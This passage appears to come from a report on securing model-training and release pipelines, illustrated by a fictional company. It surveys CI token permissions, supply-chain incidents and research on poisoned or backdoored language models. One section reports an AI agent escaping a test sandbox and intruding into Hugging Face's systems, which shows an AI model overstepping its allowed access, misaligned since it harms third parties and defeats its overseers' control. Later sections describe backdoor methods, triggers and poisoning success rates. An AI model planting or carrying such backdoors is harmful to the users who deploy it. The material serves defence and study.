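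Granite's main limitation for a model pipeline is that it controls only GITHUB_TOKEN. It does not cover stored secrets, personal access tokens or workflow identity tokens, which usually give access to a model registry. A malicious package in Larkfield's training job could still use the training role to store a poisoned checkpoint. It could also alter the checkpoint on the runner's disk before a later step uploaded it, because steps share their files.

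Granite would therefore help most in a project that releases models through GitHub, for instance as a container image, from a job that also runs a lot of outside code. Larkfield would gain little, because after its rewrite the only job that can write to the repository runs a single command, and narrow cloud roles protect the rest.

Moazen and colleagues presented the system to GitHub, which acknowledged the benefits of step-level permissions. They report that GitHub is currently working on other protections, such as making actions immutable.

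### Tools that work out which permissions a job needs

A team that stays with GitHub's own rules still has to decide what to put in each `permissions` block. Palo Alto Networks' *GitHub Actions Opt-Out Permissions Model* notes that action developers rarely document the permissions their actions need. The company built a tool, PiPER, to infer these permissions from the code.

COSSETER, a research tool presented in 2026, uses static analysis, which means it reads an action's code without running it. StepSecurity keeps a file of permissions for each action in its knowledge base and adds them up over all the actions in a job. Both approaches work before the workflow has ever run, but neither accounts for how a particular workflow uses an action.

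Moazen and colleagues compared both tools with what Granite observed. Their 39 jobs contained 178 pairs of a job and an action:

| Result | COSSETER | StepSecurity's knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with any information | 46 | 123 |
| Same permissions as observed | 33 | 105 |
| Extra permissions only | 10 | 8 |
| Missing permissions only | 3 | 7 |
| Both extra and missing | 0 | 3 |

An extra permission leaves a step with more access than it used, and a missing one would break the job. Two of COSSETER's three omissions involved actions that push a commit by running git as a separate program. COSSETER looks for calls to GitHub in the action's JavaScript code, so it did not find the push or the write permission that the push requires.

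The comparison somewhat favours Granite, because Granite's own observations are the standard. A permission that went unused in the test may be needed in another run. For example, one action opens a pull request only if the job has changed files, so COSSETER correctly listed the permission for it. In six of COSSETER's ten cases, though, the action uploads files with a different token and never needs the permission.

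The 46.3% figure also relies on StepSecurity's list, which had no entry for 55 of the 178 pairs, nearly a third. A job whose actions are mostly missing from the list can appear to have only one step, so the survey probably missed some over-privileged jobs.

GitHub's free Monitor action, released as a public beta in 2023, observes jobs as they run. It sends a job's traffic through a local proxy, records the requests to GitHub and recommends the smallest set of permissions that would have allowed them. A companion tool, Advisor, combines the results of several runs. Both tools recommend permissions for a whole job but do not enforce them.

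GitHub Security Lab's *GitHub token permissions Monitor action* lists several limitations. The Monitor does not work on Windows runners, and it misses requests made through GraphQL, one of GitHub's two programming interfaces. It also misses any use of the token by an outside service that received it from the job.

Moazen and colleagues compared the Monitor with Granite on 30 jobs. After they set aside reads of public data, the two tools agreed on 27. In the other three, the Monitor missed a permission that the job needed. Two of those jobs uploaded a container image to GitHub's registry, which requires `packages: write`. If a team serves its model from such an image and grants only the permissions the Monitor lists, its release would fail. Seven other jobs lost their connection to GitHub after running for an hour with the Monitor, perhaps because it also intercepts the runner's own messages.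 The Monitor is therefore a poor choice for a ten-hour training job.

Larkfield can try the Monitor on a shortened training run with a few hundred conversations, since the permissions do not depend on the amount of data. It should also include a run that fails, because error handling may need other permissions. Most of its jobs hardly need this test, as an engineer can see that they only download code. These tools are more useful for an old workflow with a dozen actions and no record of why it has `write-all`.

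### Leaked tokens that can change models

An attacker who finds a working registry token in public does not need to enter a pipeline. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes a November 2023 search of GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face tokens that people had left in their code. Researchers at the security company Lasso sent each token to a Hugging Face service that reports its owner and permissions, and found 1,681 that still worked.

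Of these, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's account. The researchers had full access to the accounts behind three well-known families of open models: Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and BigScience's Bloom. To confirm this access, they created an empty model repository called "test" in Meta's account. They could also have changed 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month.

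Write access on the Hub covers the weights, so these tokens combined the powers that Larkfield divides among its training, registration and promotion roles. Many of the owners, including Meta, revoked their tokens on the day Lanyado reported them. After a later breach, Hugging Face removed organisation-wide tokens and improved its system for finding and revoking leaked ones, according to SecurityWeek. It also planned to replace the old read and write tokens with more narrowly scoped ones.

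GitGuardian's *AI Secrets Spread Fast* reports more than 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face keys on public GitHub in 2025, about the same as the year before. That count can't be compared directly with Lasso's, because Lasso counted only tokens that still worked when the researchers tried them.

In November 2025, Wiz's *Exposure Report* examined the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, leaving out the few without a presence on GitHub. It found verified leaks at 65% of the rest. The researchers searched old commits, deleted copies of repositories, workflow logs and employees' personal accounts, where ordinary scanners seldom look. One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub.

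One unnamed company had left a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork, and the token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Keys for Weights & Biases, the experiment-tracking service, exposed the training data behind many private models at the same company. Wiz does not report how many of the leaked credentials allowed write access. Its examples show that outsiders could have copied private models, but not whether they could have altered them.

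Nobody seems to have repeated the study in 2026. The closest successor is Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of AI Training Data for Secrets*, which reports 349 working GitHub personal access tokens in data used to train AI models, 223 of them with full write access to repositories. Because the tokens were found in the data itself, their owners need not have had any connection to AI. A personal access token can last for months and cover many repositories. If one belonged to a Larkfield engineer, a thief could use it to change the training script, regardless of the workflow's own permissions.

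### Private repositories and hidden settings

The leading AI companies keep almost all the workflows that train and release their models in private repositories, and none of these surveys covers those workflows. The open-source projects in the Granite survey may be a poor guide to them. The survey's 500 workflows averaged about 26 jobs each, while Larkfield's workflow has five.

Private pipelines could be better or worse than public ones. A large AI company can pay a security team to review its workflows, which a volunteer project can't. But GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) finds internal repositories about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets written directly into the code. GitGuardian suggests that teams are less careful when they expect no outsiders to look. That result covers companies in general and concerns stored secrets, not job permissions.

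Outsiders cannot see the settings that matter most, even in a public repository. In *Action Required*, Kubo, Kanei and colleagues (2026) studied 338,812 public repositories but could measure only five of the 16 security practices that GitHub recommends, partly because some of the others depend on settings that only an owner can view. None of the five concerned the CI token's permissions, and their adoption ranged from 0.6% to 52.9%. In a survey of 102 developers, 71.6% of those who had not adopted one particular practice did not know about it, so lack of awareness may explain non-adoption more than reluctance does.

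Larkfield's most important limits would be just as hard to measure from outside. Its workflow file shows that the promotion job uses an environment called `production`, but not whether the environment has a reviewer. The file also names the job's cloud role, but the role's permissions and trust policy are in AWS, so a survey of public files could not distinguish it from a role that can rewrite every model in the registry.

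A company can do this count itself because it can see all its settings. For each job, Larkfield lists the write permissions, the secrets, the cloud role and what that role can change. In its current workflow, four jobs can request cloud credentials, one can write to the code repository and one can change which model customers receive. The platform team repeats the count whenever someone adds a job, and first checks whether the new job can promote a model.

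## Incident reports from compromised pipelines

Surveys of workflow files show how much access jobs have, but not what attackers do with it. The best sources on attackers' actions are the accounts victims publish afterwards. Victims can describe only what they noticed, and their first accounts are often wrong. Attackers compromised releases of LiteLLM, a widely used AI library, twice in 2026, and both times its developers had to correct their early explanation.

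### Three attacks before 2026

In January 2024 the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan disclosed how they had taken over machines that built PyTorch. The project ran outsiders' pull requests on its own servers, and only first-time contributors had to wait for approval. The researchers got a typo correction accepted, then sent a second pull request whose code stayed on a server after its job ended. From there they could capture the credentials of later jobs, including GITHUB_TOKENs with write access, personal access tokens that covered more than 90 of the organisation's repositories, and AWS keys that could upload PyTorch releases.

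Stawinski and Khan reported the problem privately in August 2023 and released no malicious version. If every outsider had needed approval, someone would have had to approve the pair's code before it ran on the server, and a fresh machine for each job would have confined that code to one job. Narrower GITHUB_TOKENs would have helped less, because the AWS keys and personal tokens had their own permissions.

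Ultralytics publishes a popular library for detecting objects in images. On 4 December 2024 attackers used a malicious branch name to run commands in one of its workflows, and planted files in a cache that the release workflow also used. The release job restored those files and built version 8.3.41 with a cryptocurrency miner inside. That version stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours. The maintainers' replacement, version 8.3.42, contained the miner too.

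Ultralytics used trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts a workflow identity token instead of a stored one. The genuine release job presented a genuine token for these two releases, so the attackers did not need a stolen password. Three days later, they published two more versions with a stored PyPI token that Ultralytics had never revoked. Those uploads had no provenance attestation and matched no activity in the repository, so investigators could tell them apart from the project's own releases. Revoking the old token would have prevented the second pair, but the release job would have had to ignore the shared cache to prevent the first.

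In March 2025 an attacker obtained a personal access token belonging to the bot account that maintained `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action used by more than 23,000 repositories. The attacker used it to point most of the action's version tags to code that printed a job's secrets into the workflow log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. GitHub took the action down the next day. The security company Endor Labs later found that 218 repositories had leaked secrets, many of them GITHUB_TOKENs that had already expired. Teams that had pinned the action to an earlier commit were safe. Other teams leaked fewer secrets if each job had access to only a few.

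### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Many AI companies install LiteLLM because it lets programs call models from more than a hundred providers through one interface. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner that Aqua Security maintains.

Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace the Trivy compromise to a workflow that used `pull_request_target`. Aqua had noticed a credential leak and tried to replace the affected credentials, but according to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), the replacement was incomplete and left the attackers a way in. On 19 March they used one of Aqua's service accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy and redirect version tags of its GitHub action. BoostSecurity, which attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, counts 75 of 76 tags redirected, while the Eclipse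 Foundation counts 76 of 77.

LiteLLM's CI/CD pipeline, which ran on CircleCI, used the scanner Trivy to check LiteLLM's code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a version and that every step shared one environment. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI, Docker and GitHub's container registry, so the compromised scanner could read credentials it did not need.

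According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers appear to have uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI on 24 March, without using LiteLLM's pipeline. Both versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys from any machine that ran them. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM at first suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account.

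Any of several ordinary measures would have stopped this attack. A pinned scanner would not have changed when Aqua's did. Running the scanner in a separate job without publishing credentials would have contained it even if it was compromised, and trusted publishing would have left no long-lived PyPI token to copy. Users could also protect themselves by fixing package versions. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its build did this. Larkfield's list of digests would have protected its training job in the same way. Without that list, a routine installation during those 40 minutes could have given the attackers temporary credentials for the training role, which can write checkpoints.

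After the attack, LiteLLM's developers split testing, scanning and publishing into isolated environments, started replacing stored credentials with temporary ones and signed their container images. They also deleted about 6,000 old branches, because a forgotten branch can contain an unsafe workflow.

### Malicious releases with valid attestations

TanStack is a family of JavaScript packages for building websites. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages to npm, the main JavaScript package registry, within six minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes how the attacker exploited an unsafe `pull_request_target` workflow, poisoned a cache and extracted a token from a running job.

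On 10 May the attacker prepared a copy of the TanStack repository, and on 11 May opened a pull request. The pull request's workflow run planted files in the shared cache, which the release workflow then restored. Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code* reports that the packages went out through TanStack's legitimate release pipeline after the attacker's code had taken over the runner. The code could reach the credential that the release job was authorised to hold, and no maintainer's npm password was involved.

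As a result, the malicious packages carried valid provenance attestations, according to *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise* (GDS K S, 2026). The attestations were accurate because TanStack's pipeline had produced the files. An attestation records where a file came from, not whether the job that made it was compromised, so a user who checked the attestations would have accepted the packages. In the second pair of Ultralytics releases, by contrast, a missing attestation revealed the attack.

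An outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. The maintainers deprecated the affected versions within the hour, but deprecation only shows a warning, so people could still install the packages until npm removed the files later that evening.

GitHub's cache change came in June 2026, a month too late to stop the May attack. A release job that never restored from a cache would have been safe from it. Narrower permissions would have made little difference, since a job that publishes packages needs permission to publish them. Human approval would have helped only if the attacker had to start an unexpected release, because a maintainer approving a planned release would have seen nothing unusual.

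The malware also used stolen credentials to spread to other projects, and here the published counts differ:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 42 packages, 84 versions | TanStack alone |
| At least 169 packages, 373 versions | The whole wave on npm and PyPI, as of 12 May |
| Over 170 npm packages and 2 PyPI packages | The whole wave, in LiteLLM's later summary |

The first line is settled. The second comes from *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, in which NewMaxx (2026) combined figures from two security companies and warned that they were still changing. The third comes from LiteLLM, which checked whether the wave had affected its own software. The two totals are close when packages and versions are counted separately, and both accounts are consistent with two affected packages on PyPI. NewMaxx identifies these as `guardrails-ai` and version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`.

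`mistralai` is a Python library that programs use to call Mistral AI's models over the internet. It contains no model weights, so the malicious version threatened its users' credentials and not the models directly. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service without using the library.

NewMaxx also attributes to TeamPCP an earlier compromise on PyPI of Lightning, a framework for training PyTorch models. This compromise is more worrying for a model developer than the May wave that followed, because Lightning runs inside the training job, where it can read the data, change the weights in memory and use whatever credential saves the checkpoint. The evidence of valid attestations concerns TanStack and doesn't establish that the malicious Lightning and Mistral releases had them too.

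heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) passes on Socket's advice about which secrets to replace first: npm tokens, then GitHub tokens and OIDC trust settings, then AWS credentials. Victims should isolate the infected machine before they start, because NewMaxx lists among the malware's features a wiper that acts when somebody revokes a stolen token.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies affected through TanStack. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attackers stayed within the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems. A model developer should have the same separation, so that an attacker with access to the code repository cannot change the live model.

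### LiteLLM's second compromise

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains how this happened, and The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds the exact times. All times are in UTC.

1. **27 May.** Somebody at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to an experimental platform for coding agents. The team noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it.
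2. **10 October.** An attacker used the key to enter the platform and found the GitHub token with which its agents opened pull requests. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no narrower limits.
3. **10 October, 22:11.** With the owner's token, the attacker pushed workflows to temporary branches. The workflows sent out the secrets available to the pipeline, including the tokens of two engineers. The attacker deleted both runs minutes later.
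4. **21 October, 10:08 to 11:08.** The attacker tried to get a change to the release repository approved and failed. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions, and pointed the release job at a lookalike repository.
5. **11:39.** Using one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it, the attacker published version 1.107.0 to PyPI. Container images followed at 11:46.
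6. **11:53.** The attacker deleted the records of the release runs.

An outside researcher reported the attack at 12:06, but Jensen and Wang write that the team learned of it only shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, after it had been up for an hour and three quarters. The container images stayed up for another hour because the team had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry. The attacker had also changed general tags such as `latest`, so a company that requested the image by tag instead of by digest could receive the malicious version without choosing to upgrade.

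The improvements LiteLLM made after March addressed a different weakness from the one exploited in October. Isolating jobs stops a bad scanner from reading a publishing credential, but the October attacker controlled an account that could define the jobs. Deleting old branches did not help because the attacker could create new ones. Checking the container image's signature would have shown users only that LiteLLM's pipeline had signed it.

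Revoking one key in May would have prevented everything that followed, and a narrower token on the agent platform would have prevented most of it. Agents that open pull requests have to push branches, but they do not need an owner's power to disable approvals. Even a narrow token has some risk, because a branch can contain an altered script that the pipeline runs.

At first, the attacker could not get the change to the release repository approved, and had to use the owner's token in a way that left conspicuous entries in the audit log. Normally a release also needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to release more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. Two stolen tokens were then enough to do both. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that an attacker with the owner's token could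 have removed the rule anyway.

Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found traces of the workflows that stole the engineers' tokens. The workflows ran 11 days before the release, so an alert for new workflow files on unexpected branches, or for deleted runs, might have exposed the attacker before then.

Larkfield's arrangements have the same weakness. An owner of its GitHub organisation can edit the promotion workflow, remove the reviewer from the production environment and start a run. AWS would issue credentials for the promotion role, because every claim in the identity token would be true. The owner could also change the evaluation script so that a planted checkpoint gets a passing report. The security team's AWS account would still hold the audit records, but customers would already have the model.

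To prevent this, Larkfield needs at least one approval that a GitHub owner cannot change. For instance, two employees could sign each promotion with hardware keys, and the serving system could check both signatures before it loads a model. The company should also have very few owners, who use their owner accounts only for administration and never give their tokens to a tool.

### Stolen tokens used in bulk

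Other attackers in 2026 aimed at any repository they could reach. The Megalodon campaign affected 5,561 repositories on 18 May, and a larger one, wfx-loot, began on 10 November. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes an attacker who already had valid GitHub tokens for many developers and bots and did not exploit any flaw in GitHub Actions.

The attacker opened a harmless-looking pull request as a probe in each repository that a token could write to. If the token's permissions and the repository's settings allowed it, the attacker then pushed a script to the default branch. When the pipeline ran the script, it collected the job's secrets and cloud credentials and tried to keep access to the victim's AWS and Azure accounts even after the victim replaced those credentials. The attacker usually reverted the commit and deleted the pipeline run within a minute.

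By the morning of 12 November, StepSecurity could find more than 63,000 of the campaign's probe pull requests, about 90% of them still open. These were attempts to find a way in, so 63,000 is not the number of victims. StepSecurity puts the number of repositories that received the malicious script in the thousands, while Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* gives a larger number in its headline. Neither is an exact count of the repositories in which the script ran, and the deleted runs make one hard to produce.

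GitHub had issued some of the tokens to an app run by Fly.io, a hosting company, so that the app could act for its users. StepSecurity traced 173 of the probes, from 19 accounts, to that app. It found no evidence that anyone had broken into Fly.io, and most of the activity relied on other credentials, such as personal access tokens. The app had permission to write code and manage workflow runs, which was enough for the whole attack. A developer who connects such an app to a work account therefore gives it a route into the company's pipeline.

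Requiring a second person to approve each change to the default branch would have stopped the direct push, unless the stolen token could bypass that rule. Protecting only the folder of workflow files would not have been enough, because the attacker sometimes put the malicious code in a shell script that the pipeline already ran. At Larkfield, the equivalent would be a few malicious lines added to `train.py`.

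Blocking known attack servers also stopped working within two days, because the attacker switched to sending stolen data through the messaging service Telegram. A list of permitted destinations would have worked better, since few build jobs need to contact Telegram. StepSecurity gives a simple way to look for past attacks. GitHub numbers workflow runs in order, so a missing number just after a suspicious commit suggests that somebody deleted the evidence.

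Narrow permissions inside the workflow would have reduced what the script could collect, though they would not have kept this attacker out. If someone had pushed the script into Larkfield's training job, it would have obtained the training role but no promotion credential.

### An AI agent inside Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent gained write access to code at Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that its models were responsible. It said they had escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face in an unintended attempt to solve the test.

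The agent entered through a service that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials there and used them to move between internal systems from 9 to 13 July. Much of its access came from one shared account. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a configuration mistake had given that account full administrative rights over several clusters of machines. With narrower rights, the same stolen credential would have given the agent far less access.

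The agent also took over a GitHub App (an automated account with its own permissions) that could write code and pull requests. It opened a pull request to see how the pipeline would react. In its summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), noze reports that a review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. Published packages and container images matched their expected digests.

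Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. This is reassuring, but slightly weaker than the finding for packages and images, whose matching digests are positive evidence that the files had not changed. noze points out that no outside investigator has confirmed the account.

Hugging Face could give a fairly precise answer because it had a record of what its packages and images should contain. It was less prepared to notice the intrusion as it happened. Several monitoring systems raised alerts, but the agent had been active for days before the alerts were combined in a way that showed an urgent response was needed.

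### Where narrower permissions would have worked

The table counts the two pairs of Ultralytics releases separately because the attackers used different credentials for them. "Narrower permissions" covers the permissions of cloud keys, personal tokens and apps as well as GITHUB_TOKEN. The table omits Megalodon.

| Attack | Would narrower permissions have contained it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch runners | Partly | Later jobs on the same machine would have exposed less |
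| Ultralytics, first two releases | No | The malicious files were inside the authorised release job |
| Ultralytics, last two releases | No | A publishing token has to be able to publish, and this one should no longer have existed |
| `tj-actions/changed-files` | Partly | Each affected job would have leaked less |
| LiteLLM, March | Yes | The scanner did not need publishing credentials |
| TanStack | No | The malicious files were inside the authorised release job |
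| LiteLLM, October | Mostly | The agent platform did not need an owner's token |
| wfx-loot | Partly | The attacker could still have run code, but with less to steal |
| Hugging Face | Partly | The shared account would have opened fewer systems |

Narrower permissions would have contained two of the nine attacks and reduced the harm in four. The sample is small and includes only attacks that projects noticed and published, so these proportions may not hold for pipelines in general. Limits worked, or would have worked, where an attacker found a credential somewhere it wasn't needed. A narrow GITHUB_TOKEN alone would not have prevented any of the nine attacks, because the attackers used other credentials to publish or spread.

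In the other three, the attackers used a credential for its intended purpose. Revoking the leftover Ultralytics token would have prevented its misuse. For TanStack and the first two Ultralytics releases, the solution was to keep untrusted files out of the publishing job.

A model developer can follow that advice only in part, because the training job also produces a model that customers will eventually use, and it needs a lot of outside code to run. If attackers compromised Larkfield's training framework as they did Lightning, the malicious code could change the weights before the job saved them, and every digest recorded afterwards would match the altered weights.

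### Whether anyone altered a model

None of the victims in these cases reported altered weights. Attackers changed packages, container images, actions and scripts, usually to steal credentials. Some attackers had, or could have obtained, the access needed to change a model. An attacker with the Hugging Face tokens that Lanyado found in 2023, for example, could have replaced the weights of Llama 2.

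Attackers may have had little reason to backdoor models. A stolen cloud key is useful within minutes, and a cryptocurrency miner starts earning as soon as it runs. A backdoored model is useful only if somebody deploys it and the attacker can then send it the input that triggers the backdoor. The groups behind these campaigns were working fast and at scale, and nothing suggests they would have spent weeks preparing a checkpoint.

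The lack of reports is still weak evidence that nobody has done it. Outsiders discovered several of these attacks because the packages were public and security companies scan new releases within minutes. Nobody outside Larkfield examines version 42 of its support assistant. The malicious packages also behaved like malware, reading password files and contacting unfamiliar servers. A poisoned checkpoint can do harm through ordinary answers, without opening a file or a network connection.

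Even a company that suspects tampering has less evidence to check if the target was model weights rather than software. After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code and confirmed that they matched. A company can't check weights this way, because training does not repeat exactly. It can use digests to detect that somebody replaced a finished checkpoint, but if the attacker interfered during training, there is no clean digest to compare, so it has to look for the change in the model's behaviour.

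## Experiments with poisoned checkpoints

Since 2017, researchers have deliberately planted backdoors in models and then run ordinary tests on them. In most of these experiments the test scores barely changed, even though they are the obvious place to look for a change in a model's behaviour.

### Why a backdoored model keeps its scores

An attacker who plants a backdoor through training uses two sets of examples: ordinary inputs with normal answers, and inputs that contain the backdoor trigger with the answers the attacker wants. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, express the goal as a single quantity that training tries to reduce. In simplified form it is:

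**total error = (1 − α) × error on ordinary inputs + α × error on triggered inputs**

The attacker chooses α, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the triggered examples count towards the total training loss. Worse answers to ordinary inputs would raise that loss, so training pushes the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

A benchmark then measures the model almost entirely on ordinary inputs. Let A be the model's accuracy on those, T its accuracy on triggered inputs and q the share of test items that contain the trigger. Then:

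**score = (1 − q) × A + q × T**

Suppose one in every million possible test questions contains the trigger. The chance that a test of 10,000 questions includes the trigger at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the score equals A, however badly the model behaves when triggered. If the test included one triggered question, a wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points. A test ten times as long would still have only about a 10% chance of containing the trigger.

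A rare trigger is little obstacle to the attacker, because anyone can open a chat with Larkfield's assistant and type it. Some triggers cannot appear in a test by accident. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that does well in every evaluation until a certain date in 2027 appears in its terminal.

Poisoning may also lower A slightly, but sampling error can hide this. A score's standard error, the typical size of its random error, is √(A(1 − A)/n) for n questions. At 85% accuracy on 14,000 questions, it is about 0.3 percentage points, so a loss of 0.2 points would not stand out. On Larkfield's 1,000 questions, where version 41 scored 93%, it is 0.8 points. Larkfield can reduce the error by comparing two versions question by question. But retraining without poisoning also changes some answers, so a small loss would still not look suspicious.

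### From image classifiers to language models

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced BadNets in 2017. Their image classifiers handled ordinary pictures normally but gave the attacker's chosen answer when a picture contained a particular pattern, as *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. One model wrote secure code unless a particular year appeared in its prompt, in which case it wrote vulnerable code. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Anthropic showed that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors.

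Both teams controlled the training. Later experiments vary in how much the attacker controls, from a few documents in someone else's training data to the finished weights.

### Poisoned training data

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect whether a model was trained on a dataset without permission. The researchers added texts that taught a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, without including that pair in the data. The added texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. They trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found no significant loss of performance on seven common benchmarks.

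The measure of success was lenient, since a secret token counted if it ranked among the model's 20 most likely next tokens, even though the model might never have written it. A search of the training data for the unwanted behaviour would have found nothing, which is worrying for a defender.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on every model tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The paper reported the same pattern in fine-tuning. Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

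*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training run, and that 100 documents were generally too few. It also cautions that the trigger only made the models write gibberish. A backdoor that steals data may need more documents, and much larger models may respond differently.

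Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of general text. The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software fix, and stated as fact that a certain command belonged with certain file paths.

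When Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of the triggered test prompts. The average rate per attempt could be as low as about 8%, but 32 attempts is still a fair test for an agent that many people use every day.

At that rate, the poison came to roughly 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 that caused gibberish output. The attack still worked occasionally when the researchers cut the poison to one part in 200,000, or about 2,500 documents.

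### Changed training code

An attacker who can edit the training code can change how the model learns as well as the data it learns from. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that start from a row of masked words and fill them in over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. Normal training masks words and teaches the model to restore them. The researchers changed this process for the poisoned examples so the model also learned to turn the trigger into the attacker's text.

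The attack succeeded nearly every time, including on a model with 8 billion parameters, and largely preserved the quality of ordinary output. It did much better than poisoned data alone. Cao and colleagues designed the data-poisoning attack used in that comparison because nobody had published one for these models, and a better one might narrow the gap. Larkfield's model generates text from left to right, so the method would not apply to it directly.

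Code that comes with a downloaded model can also be malicious. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack in which such code picks out secrets from a company's data during fine-tuning, so that the attacker can later extract them from the model. This attack is aimed at theft, but code that plants a backdoor would run in the same place.

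### Fine-tuning a coding agent

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a November study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, assumes an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result. The study used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, as coding agents that read files and run commands on a user's machine. When an agent encountered the trigger in a file or a command's output, it was meant to run a harmful command, such as one that deleted the user's work or gave the attacker access to the machine.

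The researchers trained each model in two stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate recorded sessions, some of them poisoned. Each poisoned session had a clean twin without the trigger, which taught the model to react to the trigger and not to the text around it. This stage planted the backdoor but lowered the model's scores.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted coding tasks and a program rewarded its successes. The smaller model recovered most of its lost performance after 12 steps, and its backdoor worked as well as before.

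After both stages, the smaller model ran the harmful command in 96.2% of triggered trials on code repositories that were not in its training data.

Planting this backdoor required many poisoned sessions. When the researchers added poisoned sessions equal to 10% of their roughly 2,400 clean ones, the attack never worked on unfamiliar repositories. At 50%, or about 1,200 poisoned sessions, it worked most of the time. Poisoned sessions then made up a quarter of the final training set, which also included their clean twins. Someone who runs the fine-tuning could add that many, but an outsider who slips a few examples into a company's data could hardly do so.

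Syros and colleagues also built a backdoor that worked only when the agent had a particular tool. The larger model responded to the trigger in 95.0% of trials with the tool and in none without it. If Larkfield built such an agent and tested it without the tool, the tests would miss the backdoor even if somebody guessed the trigger.

### Editing a finished model

In each model, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft changed fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers. They looked in the last layer for dormant neurons, whose removal hardly affects the model's predictions on ordinary text. They then rewrote a few of these so that each responded to the trigger and pushed the model towards the next piece of the attacker's text. Producing a short command takes about one neuron per token.

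In an 8-billion-parameter model for terminal work, editing seven of the layer's more than 12,000 neurons with 23 training examples was enough to make the model predict the attacker's text in at least 98.8% of triggered cases. A 27-billion-parameter model was harder to edit. The attack succeeded in 51.0% of cases with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. These rates come from recorded sessions, so they may not hold for an agent that acts freely.

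The idea came from an AI coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2026, and the researchers think such agents make these attacks easier to build. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

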